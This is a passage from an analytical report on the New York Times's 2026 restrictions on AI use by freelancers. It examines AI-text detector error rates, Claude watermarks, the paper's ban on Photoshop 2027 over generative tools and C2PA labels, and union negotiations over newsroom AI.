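The researchers checked Pangram against 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. It flagged only five, a false positive rate of 0.10% with "mixed" verdicts included. They also examined ten reporters who had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost nothing these reporters wrote before ChatGPT but 40% of their work from 2025, so their natural styles are unlikely to explain the flags. None of the ten disclosed AI use or answered the researchers' emails.

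A comparison with GPTZero is less reassuring. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had classed as human, but it also classed as human 108 of the 500 that Pangram had classed as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different treatment of mixed texts, which isn't very convincing because they had already counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. GPTZero may miss more AI text, as other tests suggest, but then its agreement with Pangram is weaker support for Pangram's numbers.

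The summer sample also leaned towards local papers and left out most sites without an active RSS feed, the automatic list of new articles that the researchers used. They warn against treating a flag as proof against any individual journalist. For the Times's opinion section, a rate of 2.94% is nearly thirty times the 0.10% that false positives would explain, so most of the flags probably reflect some use of AI. But the flags don't show who used it, because Pangram checked the published versions, and the Times's own staff may use approved AI tools to suggest edits.

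Albergotti repeated the exercise on a smaller scale in August 2026, three months after the email. Of 310 guest essays that the same three papers had published in the previous month, Pangram labelled ten as AI and another 40 as partly AI. It uses the AI label when it classes at least 80% of the text as AI. Twelve of the 50 essays were in the Times, and one of those labelled AI was by Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency. Neither Easterly nor the Times commented on the result. The ban had evidently not kept flagged essays out of the Times, though the rates can't be compared directly with those of 2025 because Albergotti looked only at guest writers and Pangram had changed since then.

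### Independent tests

Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero claims an average of 99.76%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a critical survey. Outside testers have measured accuracy fairly close to these figures on text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free, open-source one on news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, made almost no errors, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts. A newspaper that used the open-source detector could accuse most of its honest contributors of using AI.

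In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, or even as mixed. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. All three caught nearly all of the 297 passages that current chatbots had written from a simple request. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, and Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, found that Pangram flagged none of the 278 pieces of student writing he had from before ChatGPT. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Pangram ranked first of seven detectors.

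These samples are too small to confirm Pangram's claim of one false positive in 10,000. Even if the true rate were 0.3%, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no false positives in the 973 human texts from the last three of those sets combined.

A more serious difficulty is that most reliable samples of human writing predate ChatGPT, which is how researchers can be sure that no chatbot touched them. If people have since picked up phrases from chatbots, as Requarth believes, detectors may make more mistakes on human prose from 2026, and it is hard to assemble a trustworthy sample to test this. Requarth used to think detection was only good for estimating AI use across large populations. After going back to the research and calling independent computer scientists, he accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, but he still doubts that companies' error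 rates hold in real use.

Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against writers who learned English as a second language. Emi and Spero reported no such bias in Pangram. However, the study of AI-written books lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in a May 2026 version of Pangram, so earlier versions had still mistaken some of this writing for AI text.

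### What a low error rate means for the accused

Even a small false positive rate can produce many false accusations if few submissions are AI-written. Suppose the Times receives 1,000 submissions, of which chatbots wrote 50, and the detector catches all 50. It could still wrongly flag some of the 950 that people wrote without AI.

| False positive rate | AI-written texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
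|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.95 | 2% |

At the higher rate, nearly one in six accused writers is innocent, compared with about one in 54 at the lower rate. If chatbots had written only 1% of the submissions, half of the accusations would be false at the higher rate and 9% at the lower one.

The 0.1% rate is close to what Russell and colleagues measured on old opinion pieces, so a flag from Pangram on a newspaper essay is fairly strong evidence of AI use. It is a good reason to ask questions but not enough to end someone's work for the paper, especially since the example leaves out writers who only had a chatbot edit a few sentences, whom the detector might miss.

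Running more essays by the same person through the detector adds less certainty than it seems to, because a human style that triggers one false positive will probably trigger others. Dupré found that several of Alpert's other articles from 2026 scored above 90%, which fits either AI use or a style that Pangram misclassifies. Pangram rated his older articles, including one for the Times in 2012, as entirely human. That contrast is harder to attribute to his style, although Alpert says that his writing has changed a lot since then and that several rounds of editing at the Times shaped the new essay. The Times could settle part of this by scanning the draft he first submitted, which outsiders can't do.

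A freelancer may have little chance to contest a wrong result. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that a prospective client rejected her writing sample because several detectors had flagged it, though she says she wrote every word herself. McGraw was told why she was rejected, but the Times can stop offering assignments to a contributor without giving a reason, so someone it wrongly suspected might never learn of the suspicion.

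### Watermarks

A watermark would be better evidence than a guess based on style. Anthropic has been adding hidden patterns to text produced by Claude models launched since 2 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that text Claude has only cleaned up or translated could also carry the mark. This would help the Times enforce its rule, which covers both uses.

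But a watermark doesn't prove that the contributor broke the rule. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a quotation from Claude can carry the watermark into another document. A journalist with permission to write about chatbots might well include such a quotation. Text without a watermark may still come from another company's model. Anthropic has also so far given only limited access to the tool that detects its watermarks.

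### Declarations, drafts and spot checks

The simplest alternative is to ask writers whether they used AI, and Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers collect a statement about it with each outside submission. The Washington Post already requires guest writers to confirm that AI or editing software did not create or manipulate their work. Schnell's column shows that a general promise may achieve little, since he says he used ChatGPT before submitting it. He may not have thought of a grammar check as manipulation.

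A form with specific questions would work better. It could ask whether the writer put any part of the draft, notes or recordings into an AI tool, which tool it was, and what the writer did with the output. This is also the only practical way to apply the input rule to writers who would follow it if they knew about it. If a writer answered falsely, the Times would have a clear reason to drop them and wouldn't need to prove who wrote which sentence.

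Some people have been surprisingly frank when asked about using AI. Gilgan described her chatbots to reporters at length, Preston admitted using an AI tool when the Times questioned him, and Schnell explained his use of ChatGPT to Albergotti. These are only the answers that became public, so they can't show how many others would lie. But several of these people seem to have thought their use was acceptable, or at least easy to explain, and asking them before publication might have revealed it.

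Drafts and notes are the best check on a writer's denial of using AI. Many word processors automatically save earlier versions, so an editor can see how an essay developed. Notes and recordings show that the writer did the reporting. A tidy file history doesn't prove honesty, and someone who writes in longhand may have no file history, so editors would have to accept other evidence, such as notebooks or a conversation about the piece.

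Alpert asked whether writers must now spend extra time documenting their work in case they have to defend it. Keeping saved versions would take most people almost no time. Handing them over is more of an imposition, since early drafts can contain the names of confidential sources or family details the writer decided not to publish. The Times could make this less intrusive by looking at the drafts on a video call and keeping no copies.

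The Times could also ask for early drafts at random, so that a request would not amount to an accusation. If editors checked one accepted piece in 20, a critic who wrote 20 reviews could expect to show a draft about once. Most people who sell the paper a single personal essay would never have to show one. Modern Love publishes only about one essay a week, though, so its editors could ask every accepted writer for an early draft.

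## The ban on Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers

In November 2026 the Times's photography leaders emailed contributing photographers and told them not to use Photoshop 2027 on Times assignments for now. The instruction covers version 28.0.0, which Adobe released that month, and all later updates. Photographers may keep using Photoshop 2026, whose version numbers begin with 27.

The email became public through a post on Threads, which Deck (2026) linked to on 24 November in *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers*. The Verge reported on it the same day, and a Times spokesperson confirmed the restriction, according to Editor and Publisher.

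Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the two reasons in the email. The new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and they "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". Metadata is information stored in an image file but not visible in the picture, such as the caption or the time of the exposure. So the Times was worried that pictures might contain something no camera had recorded, and that files might carry a label readers could misunderstand.

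In the passage Slashdot reprints, The Verge treats the label as the main concern. It calls an AI tag "a blunt way of describing what happened in post-production" and says such tags could reduce readers' trust in a newspaper that barely edits its photographs. This is plausible but incomplete, because if a generative tool did alter a news photograph, the label is accurate and the Times has a problem with the picture even if no reader finds the label. In May the paper had already told freelancers that their visuals, like their writing, must be human work, so a photographer who used such a tool without noticing would have broken that rule too.

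### What the Times allows in a news photograph

The Times said in June 2025 that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, but may "make minimal adjustments to color" to reproduce them accurately. A photographer who removes a lamp post from behind a senator's head therefore breaks this standard, with or without generative AI.

The standard also rules out most of the new features in version 28.0 on Times assignments. These include Relight, which adds light sources to a finished photograph, and Generative Recompose, which moves the subjects around to fit a different format (Adobe, 2026). The standard also rules out Prompt to edit, which changes a whole picture in response to a typed request. A photographer is unlikely to use any of these features by accident.

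This makes the ban a fairly small burden for the people it affects. Someone who only crops pictures and corrects their colour loses little by staying on the old version, apart from conveniences such as faster opening and saving of large files. For the same reason, though, the prominent new features can't fully explain the email. The harder cases are familiar tools that now sometimes use generative AI.

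### Familiar tools with generative AI inside

The published passages of the email do not identify the features that worried the Times, but the Remove tool is a good candidate. The user paints over an unwanted object, and Photoshop fills the gap to match the surroundings. CreativePro, a site for designers, recommends a mode called "Auto (May Use Generative AI)". For each removal, Photoshop either uses the user's computer or sends the job to an AI model in the cloud. Photographers can see from the mode's name that it may use generative AI, but not which method Photoshop used for a particular brushstroke. Someone who chose the mode months ago may also have forgotten about it.

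Tools that run on the photographer's own computer can also use generative AI. On its page of new features, Adobe (2026) describes an on-device model for the Remove tool as generative AI and lets users choose whether such processing runs locally or in the cloud. A photographer editing without an internet connection might reasonably assume that the tool could not generate anything, but would be wrong if the on-device model was on.

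In version 28.0, the tool now also detects and removes the object's shadows, reflections and ripples. If a photographer paints over a paper cup floating in a harbour, the ripples around it may disappear too, even though the photographer did not paint over them.

Selection tools are an even less obvious case. A photographer uses them to mark part of a picture, such as a face in shadow, so that a colour adjustment affects only that part. The Verge warned that even older automated selection tools may now count as AI. Before version 28.0, Adobe added Enhance Edge, which refines the outline of a selection around hair or fur. Adobe's release notes describe the method as "RGBA diffusion", and many image generators also use diffusion. Enhance Edge removes stray colour along the outline, so it can change the picture as well as the selection. It is unclear whether Adobe counts it as a generative tool.

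Photoshop also has a new tool for skin blemishes. According to Fstoppers' *Photoshop's New Blemish Tool Keeps Skin Texture Intact*, the user moves two sliders and corrects some of the software's selections of what to remove. The tool changes the image directly, so a picture editor who opens the working file cannot hide a layer to see the original skin. Photoshop's reflection remover, by contrast, can put its changes on separate layers.

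The day after the ban became public, the photographer Marco Secchi (2026) wrote in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* that a picture editor should be able to ask what a photographer changed "and get a straight answer". He said this becomes difficult when the software has made a decision the photographer didn't know about. The photographer could then give the editor a false answer without knowing it.

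### How a label gets into the file

Adobe's labels use C2PA metadata, a standard format for recording where a file came from and what happened to it. The format is named after its developer, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to Adobe Research, the company's part in this work began in 2019, when Adobe founded a group to address trust and attribution online.

The process starts when a photographer uses what Adobe, in its FAQ on content labelling, calls a "qualifying" generative AI tool. The program attaches the metadata in the background and puts no visible mark on the picture. The record may include:

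- the application and the AI model;
- the date and time of the AI use;
- a unique identifier for the content;
- whether AI generated the whole image or modified an existing one.

The software then signs the record cryptographically. In outline, it calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs that code with a private key. If somebody later changes the picture without updating the record, a checking program will calculate a different code and report a mismatch. The signature does not prevent somebody from removing the record, since a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the old metadata.

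When the photographer sends the picture to the Times, the label normally goes with it. An editor can drop the file into Adobe's free Inspect tool and read the record. Social-media platforms and search engines can read it too, and each chooses whether and how to tell its users. This caused trouble for photographers in 2024, when Instagram used such metadata to put "Made with AI" on real photographs with small edits. Instagram later changed the notice to "AI info".

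Adobe's list of what the record may contain omits how much of the picture changed, so a retouched patch of skin the size of a fingernail and an invented crowd behind a speaker could both appear as a modification by generative AI. The Verge is right that this is imprecise, but the record is still better evidence than the percentage an AI detector gives for a text, because it comes from the program that made the change and includes the time.

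Adobe attaches this metadata only for generative features, not for what it calls "traditional AI-powered features", but the FAQ does not list the tools in either category. A list would be more useful to a photographer than anything else in it, and might have let the Times ban certain tools instead of the whole program.

### The laws and the missing off switch

Adobe's users cannot turn these labels off. The company attributes this to new transparency laws, naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. It says these laws require providers of generative AI tools to attach durable, machine-readable metadata to qualifying content created or modified with those tools. The duty Adobe describes falls on the software company rather than the photographer, which explains why photographers cannot opt out.

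Labeling rules in other countries also matter to the Times because it has contributors all over the world. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), China has required providers to put labels in the metadata of AI-generated content since September 2025. Platforms there must check for the label and show a notice, and nobody may maliciously remove or conceal it. A freelancer in Shanghai who strips an unwanted label from a file before sending it to New York could therefore break Chinese law as well as the Times's rules. South Korea also requires labels on generative AI output, but its law and official guidance don't specify whether they must be in the metadata.

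Many users confuse the automatic labels with Content Credentials, an optional feature that records a picture's editing history if the user turns it on in Photoshop's settings. The two are easy to confuse because both use the C2PA format and Adobe's own release notes sometimes call the automatic labels Content Credentials too. Press photographers can use the optional record to document that their images are authentic, as a volunteer expert called D Fosse noted in *Will content credentials ever be optional*, a March 2026 discussion on Adobe's user forum.

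D Fosse added that the tagging of generative AI was automatic and not optional. ThioJoe, another volunteer expert who also had long experience with Photoshop, doubted this because a picture made with Generative Fill and exported with Content Credentials turned off did not seem to have a tag. An Adobe forum moderator has since answered a similar question about Lightroom, the company's other main photo editor. A user had turned Content Credentials off but still found an AI label on pictures edited with Generative Remove, and the moderator explained that this was by design.

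### One blemish and two tools

Suppose a freelancer photographs a mayor for a Times profile, and the mayor has a pimple on one cheek. The freelancer could remove it with a generative tool, which replaces the spot with new skin that a model generates from the surrounding pixels and from patterns in its training images. Or the freelancer could use a traditional healing brush, which copies texture from another part of the cheek and adjusts its colour and brightness to match. On a spot this small, most readers would see no difference between the results.

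| | Generative removal | Traditional healing brush |
|---|---|---|
| New patch of skin | Generated by a model | Copied from nearby skin |
| Automatic AI label | Yes, if the tool qualifies | No |
| May 2026 rule on generative AI | Broken | Kept |
| Times standard on retouching | Broken | Broken |
| Photoshop 2027 instruction | Broken in version 28.0, kept in 2026 | Broken in version 28.0, kept in 2026 |

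The file edited with the healing brush is more troubling for a picture editor than the other one. It has no AI label, so it would pass a check for one, even though the photographer has changed the mayor's face, which the Times doesn't allow. The label identifies the kind of software used, not whether the picture is still accurate, as the paper's older standard requires.

The last row of the table shows how broad the November instruction is. A photographer opens the same portrait in version 28.0, makes it very slightly warmer and saves it. The Times permits this edit in a photograph, and Adobe says a traditional colour adjustment leaves no AI label. The photographer has still gone against the instruction by using that version of the program.

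A photographer might also want to remove a grey speck in the sky caused by dust on the camera's sensor. The speck was never in the scene, so removing it arguably makes the picture more accurate. The two sentences quoted from the Times's 2025 explanation do not mention dust, so a photographer would have to ask whether removing it is allowed. Using a generative tool to remove it would break the May rule in any case.

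### Why the 2026 version is not a guarantee

Photographers who go back to Photoshop 2026 follow the instruction, but their photos can still get an AI label because that version also has generative tools. Reflection removal, the Remove tool's on-device model and a form of Prompt to edit all predate version 28.0.

The 2026 version was also labelling files well before the Times wrote to its photographers. In June, the user ahweber (2026) complained on Adobe's forum, in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage*, that Photoshop had started marking every exported picture as made by Firefly, Adobe's family of AI models, even when no AI was involved. D Fosse replied that a couple of tools can optionally use Firefly, and that having that option on triggers the label. This doesn't fully explain why every export would be labelled. Photoshop may have had a fault,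 or the user may have had the option on without realising it, as the Times later warned could happen.

This complaint also casts some doubt on the date in the press coverage. The Verge wrote that Adobe began rolling out C2PA metadata across its apps in August. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, which The Verge linked to, describes an August rollout in CX Enterprise, a set of business products, and not in Photoshop. Adobe may well have changed Photoshop's labels that month too, but photographers were evidently finding them earlier.

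AI-edited pictures can also go unlabeled. According to Adobe's release notes, AI-generated content in versions 27.2 to 27.7 could lack Content Credentials if the user had installed Photoshop in a language other than English. Adobe has since fixed this, but a photographer who still uses one of those versions in French, for example, might send the Times an AI-edited picture with no AI label in its metadata. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a photographer avoided generative AI, and the possibility of screenshots or programs from other companies weakens it further.

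By default, Adobe's desktop app deletes the previous version of Photoshop when it installs a new one. A photographer who wants version 28.0 for other clients and Photoshop 2026 for the Times has to turn off "Remove older versions" in the advanced update settings. Photographers who have already updated can reinstall Photoshop 2026 from the same app. For now, Adobe maintains a long-term release of Photoshop 2026, which was at version 27.11.1 in November.

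The safest method in either version is to avoid the generative tools, which requires knowing which tools are generative. The Lightroom moderator suggested the non-generative Heal tool for minor retouching. This would avoid the label in Lightroom, but the Times would still object to the retouching.

### Calls for a Photoshop without AI

The photojournalist Brian Palmer, who teaches at the University of Richmond, asked Adobe for a simpler solution long before the ban. Palmer (2025) proposed "Photoshop Neutral", a version without AI that would let professionals "edit images, not fabricate them". He was thinking more about the flood of realistic AI pictures in news feeds than about labels. He thought these pictures make people doubt genuine photographs too, and hoped a tool that could not generate anything would help rebuild their trust.

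*After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe* (Foley, 2026), published after the Times's email, called for a switch to turn off Photoshop's AI. This may already be partly possible, since D Fosse claimed in March to have disabled all generative AI "everywhere". But if that requires a separate setting for each tool, a photographer can miss one, and an update can add another.

A separate program would suit a newspaper better than a switch. The Times could require photographers to use it, and they wouldn't have to remember whether the switch was on when they edited a picture three weeks earlier. But it would cost Adobe more to maintain, and the company would still have to decide whether to include features like automatic selection. Version 28.0 lets people choose between an "AI Assisted Editor" and a "Pro Editor", but Adobe presents the Pro Editor as offering precise control,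 not as being AI-free.

Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the site published its report on 24 November. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*, which came out on 4 December, mentions no later reply.

### A rule that depends on noticing

The May 2026 email was written for people who know when they are using generative AI. A writer who types a request into ChatGPT probably knows, but a photographer may not, because a removal brush can use a generative model on one stroke and perhaps not on the next. A photographer who has read the policy and agrees with all of it can therefore break it by accident. Wessling's advice to ask an editor when in doubt does not help photographers who haven't noticed the AI, because they don't know there is anything to ask about.

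The Times based its ban on a version number, which any photographer can look up, instead of a question that photographers often can't answer. This is a sensible emergency measure, though it forbids harmless work in version 28.0 and leaves the use of generative tools in the 2026 version to the photographer's judgement. It also won't last, because Adobe will eventually stop maintaining the old release. The Times has no comparable public instruction for Lightroom, where at least one user has already found the same kind of label.

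The paper could check the pictures as well as the program. Software could read the C2PA metadata of every incoming file, and an editor could ask the photographer about any label before publication. For a doubtful picture, the best evidence would be the original camera file, which an editor could compare with the finished version. The comparison would also show whether the healing brush had removed a pimple. If a picture had an unexpected label and only a trivial change, the editor would have good reason to treat it as an accident, get a clean version from the original file, and tell the photographer which setting to turn off.

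## Separate rules for staff and freelancers

The Photoshop instruction went to contributing photographers, just as the May 2026 email had gone to freelancers. Staff journalists have looser AI rules and may, for example, ask an approved tool to tighten a paragraph. After the May email, the Times told Dupré that "in-house journalists have separate guidelines for using AI and approved GenAI tools", but it does not appear to have publicly explained why the rules differ.

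### The case for stricter rules

An editor defending the split would probably argue that the company has vetted the tools staff use and trained people to use them. Staff also work every day with the same editors, who can ask how a paragraph was written. A freelancer works at home on a personal account, and the paper sees only the finished piece, so it forbids freelancers nearly all use of generative AI.

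The Times has stated only one of these points, that staff have approved tools. Semafor reported that the Times opened AI training to the newsroom, but the paper has not publicly given that training as a reason for having separate rules. The points about daily supervision and freelancers working out of sight are inferences, though fairly obvious ones.

The argument about tools is sound but limited. Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the games team and co-chair of the Guild's AI subcommittee, said in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* that management was "pushing hard" for staff to use an AI assistant called Glean, and that staff used Gemini "for a lot of stuff". Gemini is also the first chatbot the freelancer policy forbids by name. The product is the same, so the difference is presumably in the terms of the account.

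That is a good reason to give freelancers a stricter input rule, but not a stricter output rule, because a sentence that Gemini has tightened reads the same no matter whose account was used. The Times could also give accounts to its regular contributors, though that would hardly be worth the trouble for someone who sells the paper one essay.

Training is a weaker reason for separate rules. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that in April the Guild sent management a letter complaining that employees were told to use AI "ethically" but given hardly any explanation of what that meant. A union in the middle of contract talks has an interest in making this complaint, but a week after the letter the Canada bureau chief published a fabricated quotation. Training is also the easiest of these advantages to extend to freelancers, who could take an online course before their first assignment.

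Supervision did not stop the fabricated quotation either, and editors review freelance articles too. Senior journalists may also be the ones who need supervision, since Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher found in *AI Adoption by UK Journalists* that journalists with more management responsibility used AI more often. Editors do know how a long-serving reporter writes and may notice when the prose changes. That is a reason for caution with unfamiliar writers, but editors already know many freelancers. Alex Preston, for example, had been reviewing for the Times since 2021.

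The Times cannot see how a freelancer works. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, the title of a study of AI disclosure in freelance work by Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), describes what a client has to fear. Yet the study opens with a freelancer on the job platform Upwork who did ask, in March 2023, about the company's stance on ChatGPT. A near-total ban doesn't let the Times see any more, and it may let it see less, because a contributor who might have mentioned a grammar check now has a reason to keep quiet. Editors also can't see what a staff reporter does on a private phone.

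Thurman and colleagues also found no evidence that freelancers use AI more than other journalists. After controlling for age and gender, they found no significant link between a journalist's type of contract and how often they worked with AI. The data come from Britain in 2024 and don't show how carefully journalists used AI.

### What the three incidents can prove

Two of the three incidents before the May 2026 email involved freelancers. How strongly this supports a stricter rule for them depends on how much of the paper they write, a figure the Times has not published. If freelancers wrote half of all articles and were no more likely than staff to misuse AI, there would be an even chance that at least two of three incidents involved them. If they wrote a tenth, the chance would be about 3%, and the paper would have grounds to suspect that freelancers misuse AI more often than staff. Even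 then, the three incidents are only those that outsiders noticed.

The three cases also differ in seriousness. Kate Gilgan's essay contained no known false fact, and Preston's review took another critic's work. Only the staff reporter's article attributed invented words to a named politician, and the stricter rule for freelancers did not apply to the reporter.

The Times can punish freelancers more easily than staff, so difficulty in punishing them would not explain stricter rules for freelancers. The paper can drop a freelancer by offering no more work. For staff, Fox Business' *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid work* lists "just cause" protection among the benefits of the Guild's contract. Such a clause entitles an employee to due process before discipline.

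Wessling's email makes the split harder to defend. Her argument that readers can't tell freelancers from staff supports holding both to the same rule on free hotel rooms. Applied to AI, it favours one rule for everyone on what may appear in print, with a stricter rule on what people without a company account may enter into AI tools. Wessling asks contributors to meet staff standards only "as far as possible", which leaves room for exceptions, but she does not explain why editing with AI should be one.

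### What the ban costs freelancers

Pugliese ended her post on the email with a complaint that the Times holds freelancers to the same rules as staff "but still pays them pocket lint". On AI, the rules for freelancers are stricter than those for staff. In December 2022, a group of Times freelancers who joined a one-day walkout by staff also complained of "pitifully low rates" in The Nation's *We’re Freelancers, but We’re Striking in Solidarity with New York Times Employees*. Neither she nor the group gave a figure.

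The ban can lower freelancers' hourly earnings because most are paid a fee, not a wage. A hypothetical writer who gets $600 for an article that takes 20 hours earns $30 an hour. If the writer has to spend another five hours on translation and other chores that software could do, the rate drops to $24. A staff journalist who does the same chores by hand gets the same salary, and staff usually don't need to do them by hand because the company supplies the software.

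Many journalists use AI for these chores. Press Gazette reports that in the same British survey of 1,004 journalists, more than 60% used transcription tools, around half used AI for translation, and a third used it for grammar or copy-editing. Only 15% admitted to having it write a first draft. The ban was presumably aimed at AI drafting, but it also covers many people who only want their punctuation checked.

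The freelance health journalist Anna Medaris makes even smaller requests. In *5 tips for maximizing AI as a freelance journalist*, she mostly treats ChatGPT as a "savvy thesaurus", asking it, for instance, for words that mean "naive" but aren't condescending. This would be risky for a Times article. The question contains none of the draft, so it follows the input rule, but she would be using the tool to improve her writing, which the policy forbids. She could find the same word in a printed thesaurus without breaking any rule. Medaris has also used ChatGPT to keep track of which weight-loss and diabetes drugs go with which brand names. The Times has a better reason to object to this, since a wrong drug name can harm somebody, but the remedy is to check the name, not necessarily to ban the question.

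The ban on using AI to "clean up" or "rephrase" text is probably hardest on people who write in a second language. A reporter in Lima, for example, might have excellent sources but write correct, stiff English. An editor will smooth the prose once the Times accepts the article, but the reporter needs help earlier, when the editor is still comparing the draft with others by native speakers. Asking a chatbot to fix the prepositions would break the rule, and paying a human editor might use up much of the fee. It is also unclear whether the rule covers the pitch, the short message in which a freelancer proposes a story. The output rule may not apply, because a pitch is not material for publication. But a pitch often contains reporting that the writer plans to use, and the input rule would keep that out of a chatbot.

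These losses are real only if the tools help. Marina Adami, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, received replies from 45 freelancers and commissioning editors to an open call on the subject. Many more freelancers than she expected said generative AI had made them more organised and efficient, although some were sceptical. The respondents chose to write in, so they are not a representative sample, and those pleased with a new tool may have been keener to reply.

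By the end of 2026, freelancers were discussing how to use AI more than whether to. On 2 December, Medaris (2026) reported in *Freelancing and AI* on a webinar held by Study Hall, a community for freelancers, at which experienced journalists shared their "hopes, fears and advice". In her headline, she promises ways to use the tools without compromising ethics or creativity. Such advice is of limited use on a Times assignment, where freelancers may use AI to brainstorm but for little else. It may still help with work for other clients, though freelancers have to keep track of which rules apply to each job.

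### Why some freelancers may welcome it

Other freelancers have good reasons to like a human-only rule. Many used to earn a living writing articles for company blogs, and that work has shrunk as clients turned to chatbots. Study Hall's *How AI Transformed The SEO Writing Gig* cites a Freelancers Union survey in which more than half of about 300 respondents reported fewer clients or opportunities because of AI. A prestigious newspaper that buys only human work is a valuable customer for a writer in that position.

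Some, such as the essayist Livingstone, also think personal writing is better without AI. A writer who agrees loses nothing under the ban, and benefits if it keeps essays polished by chatbots from taking the few places in a column like Modern Love.

That gain depends on other contributors obeying the ban. If editors cannot detect light AI editing, only honest contributors will give it up. An unenforced ban could then leave the writers who most support it worse off than they would be under a rule that let everyone use a grammar checker.

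The ban requires contributors to submit human writing, but nothing in the email commits the Times to keep buying it. In October 2026, the magazine Current Affairs took a different approach and wrote its AI restrictions into its union contract. According to *Current Affairs says it's banning AI* (Werdmuller, 2026), the magazine's journalists may use AI in their work but may not write or illustrate articles with it. Announcing the magazine's ban, Nathan J. Robinson wrote that technology should help workers and not "replace" them. A contract gives the union a say in the rule, but Times freelancers have no union contract with the paper.

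### Whom the Guild represents

The Times Guild does not represent freelancers. Fox News describes the Guild's members as editorial, advertising and support staff. The freelancers who joined the 2022 walkout wrote that they were not Guild members. They were organisers with the Freelance Solidarity Project, part of the National Writers Union, which had more than 600 members at the time. American labour law protects collective bargaining for employees but not for independent contractors, so the Guild could not simply add freelancers to its contract.

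The Guild's complaint about a "two-tier system" at the Times concerns employees the company excludes from the union, not the separate AI rules for staff and freelancers. According to Fox Business, the Guild wants to bring in more than 50 such employees, including audio engineers, puzzle editors and some bureau chiefs. It uses the same phrase about The Athletic, the sports site the Times owns.

Contributors without a union contract can still put pressure on a newspaper. When The Wall Street Journal sent its freelance photographers a new agreement, they noticed that it let the paper sublicense their pictures, with no exclusion for AI companies. Four regular contributors anonymously started a group called Your Visual Colleagues and asked the Journal to reconsider, CJR reports.

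### The Guild's demands

The Guild presented its AI proposals at the first bargaining session, in January 2026. Aronow told NewsGuild, the parent union, that management returned them at the next session with every line struck out. Management instead offered to set up a committee to discuss AI, using language from the separate Tech Guild's contract. The newsroom already had such a committee, which Aronow co-chaired.

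The union also asked how the company was using AI and how it planned to use AI. Management answered almost none of the union's requests in detail, calling questions "overly broad" or "speculative", according to the Guild newsletter that Fox Business obtained. The old contract expired on 28 February with no new one in place.

On 7 April the Guild's AI subcommittee wrote to the publisher, the chief executive and the senior editors about Preston's review, calling the paper's AI standards "woefully inadequate". The subcommittee argued that readers lose trust in everyone at the Times when it publishes AI-generated work, "intentionally or not". The union used a freelancer's mistake to seek clearer rules for employees. This was reasonable, since its members' reputations suffer too, but the letter did nothing for freelancers who also wanted clearer rules.

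Aronow explained the main demands to Axios:

- **Disclosure:** the Times should tell readers more clearly when its journalism involves AI.
- **Performance reviews:** the contract should protect staff against the use of AI in their reviews.
- **Likeness:** the company should not imitate a journalist's face or voice without consent.

The demand about reviews seems to be about software assessing the staff, not about managers grading them on how much AI they use. Axios first described it as an objection to using AI as an evaluation metric, then corrected this. The worry is plausible, since in *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*, the NewsGuild of New York accuses the Times of using AI programs to monitor its technology workers' performance. Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer at the Times, compared this to giving journalists an arbitrary story quota.

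The Guild also wants its members to get a share of the income from AI licensing. If the Times licenses one of Aronow's articles to a publication in Brazil, he gets a percentage, but he gets nothing if it licenses the whole archive to an AI company. The Times made an AI licensing deal with Amazon in 2025. Marc Lacey, the managing editor, replied that Times journalists are "among the highest paid in the industry" and that licensing income has long paid for the newsroom. His point about pay would probably not reassure freelancers.

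### Management's replies

Management has offered a guarantee against digital replicas made without consent, and CJR's sources say it also addressed the concerns about performance reviews. But at a session on 27 April, it rejected or altered most of the remaining proposals, including one that would require human oversight of any use of AI.

That refusal looks odd because the paper's own principles already require human oversight. Jim Luttrell, the Guild's unit chair, told Fox News that the two sides agree on what the protections should be and that management just won't "put it in a contract". Lacey explained that AI changes too quickly. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative newsroom ProPublica who used to work at the Times, likewise told CJR that it was "just too soon" to know where the tools would end up.

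This is a fair reason not to list approved products in a contract that will last for years, but not to leave out a general duty of human review, which would apply to any product. The two sides could also agree to reopen the AI clause after a year.

It matters whether a promise is in a union contract, because a union can take a breach of contract to an arbitrator. Unionised journalists at Politico won such a case in 2025 over AI tools that they said violated Politico's editorial standards. At the Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy newspaper whose union contract includes AI provisions, reporters withhold their bylines from stories that the company's AI tool has repackaged. McClatchy's Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, publishes such stories under the reporter's name with a note about AI assistance.

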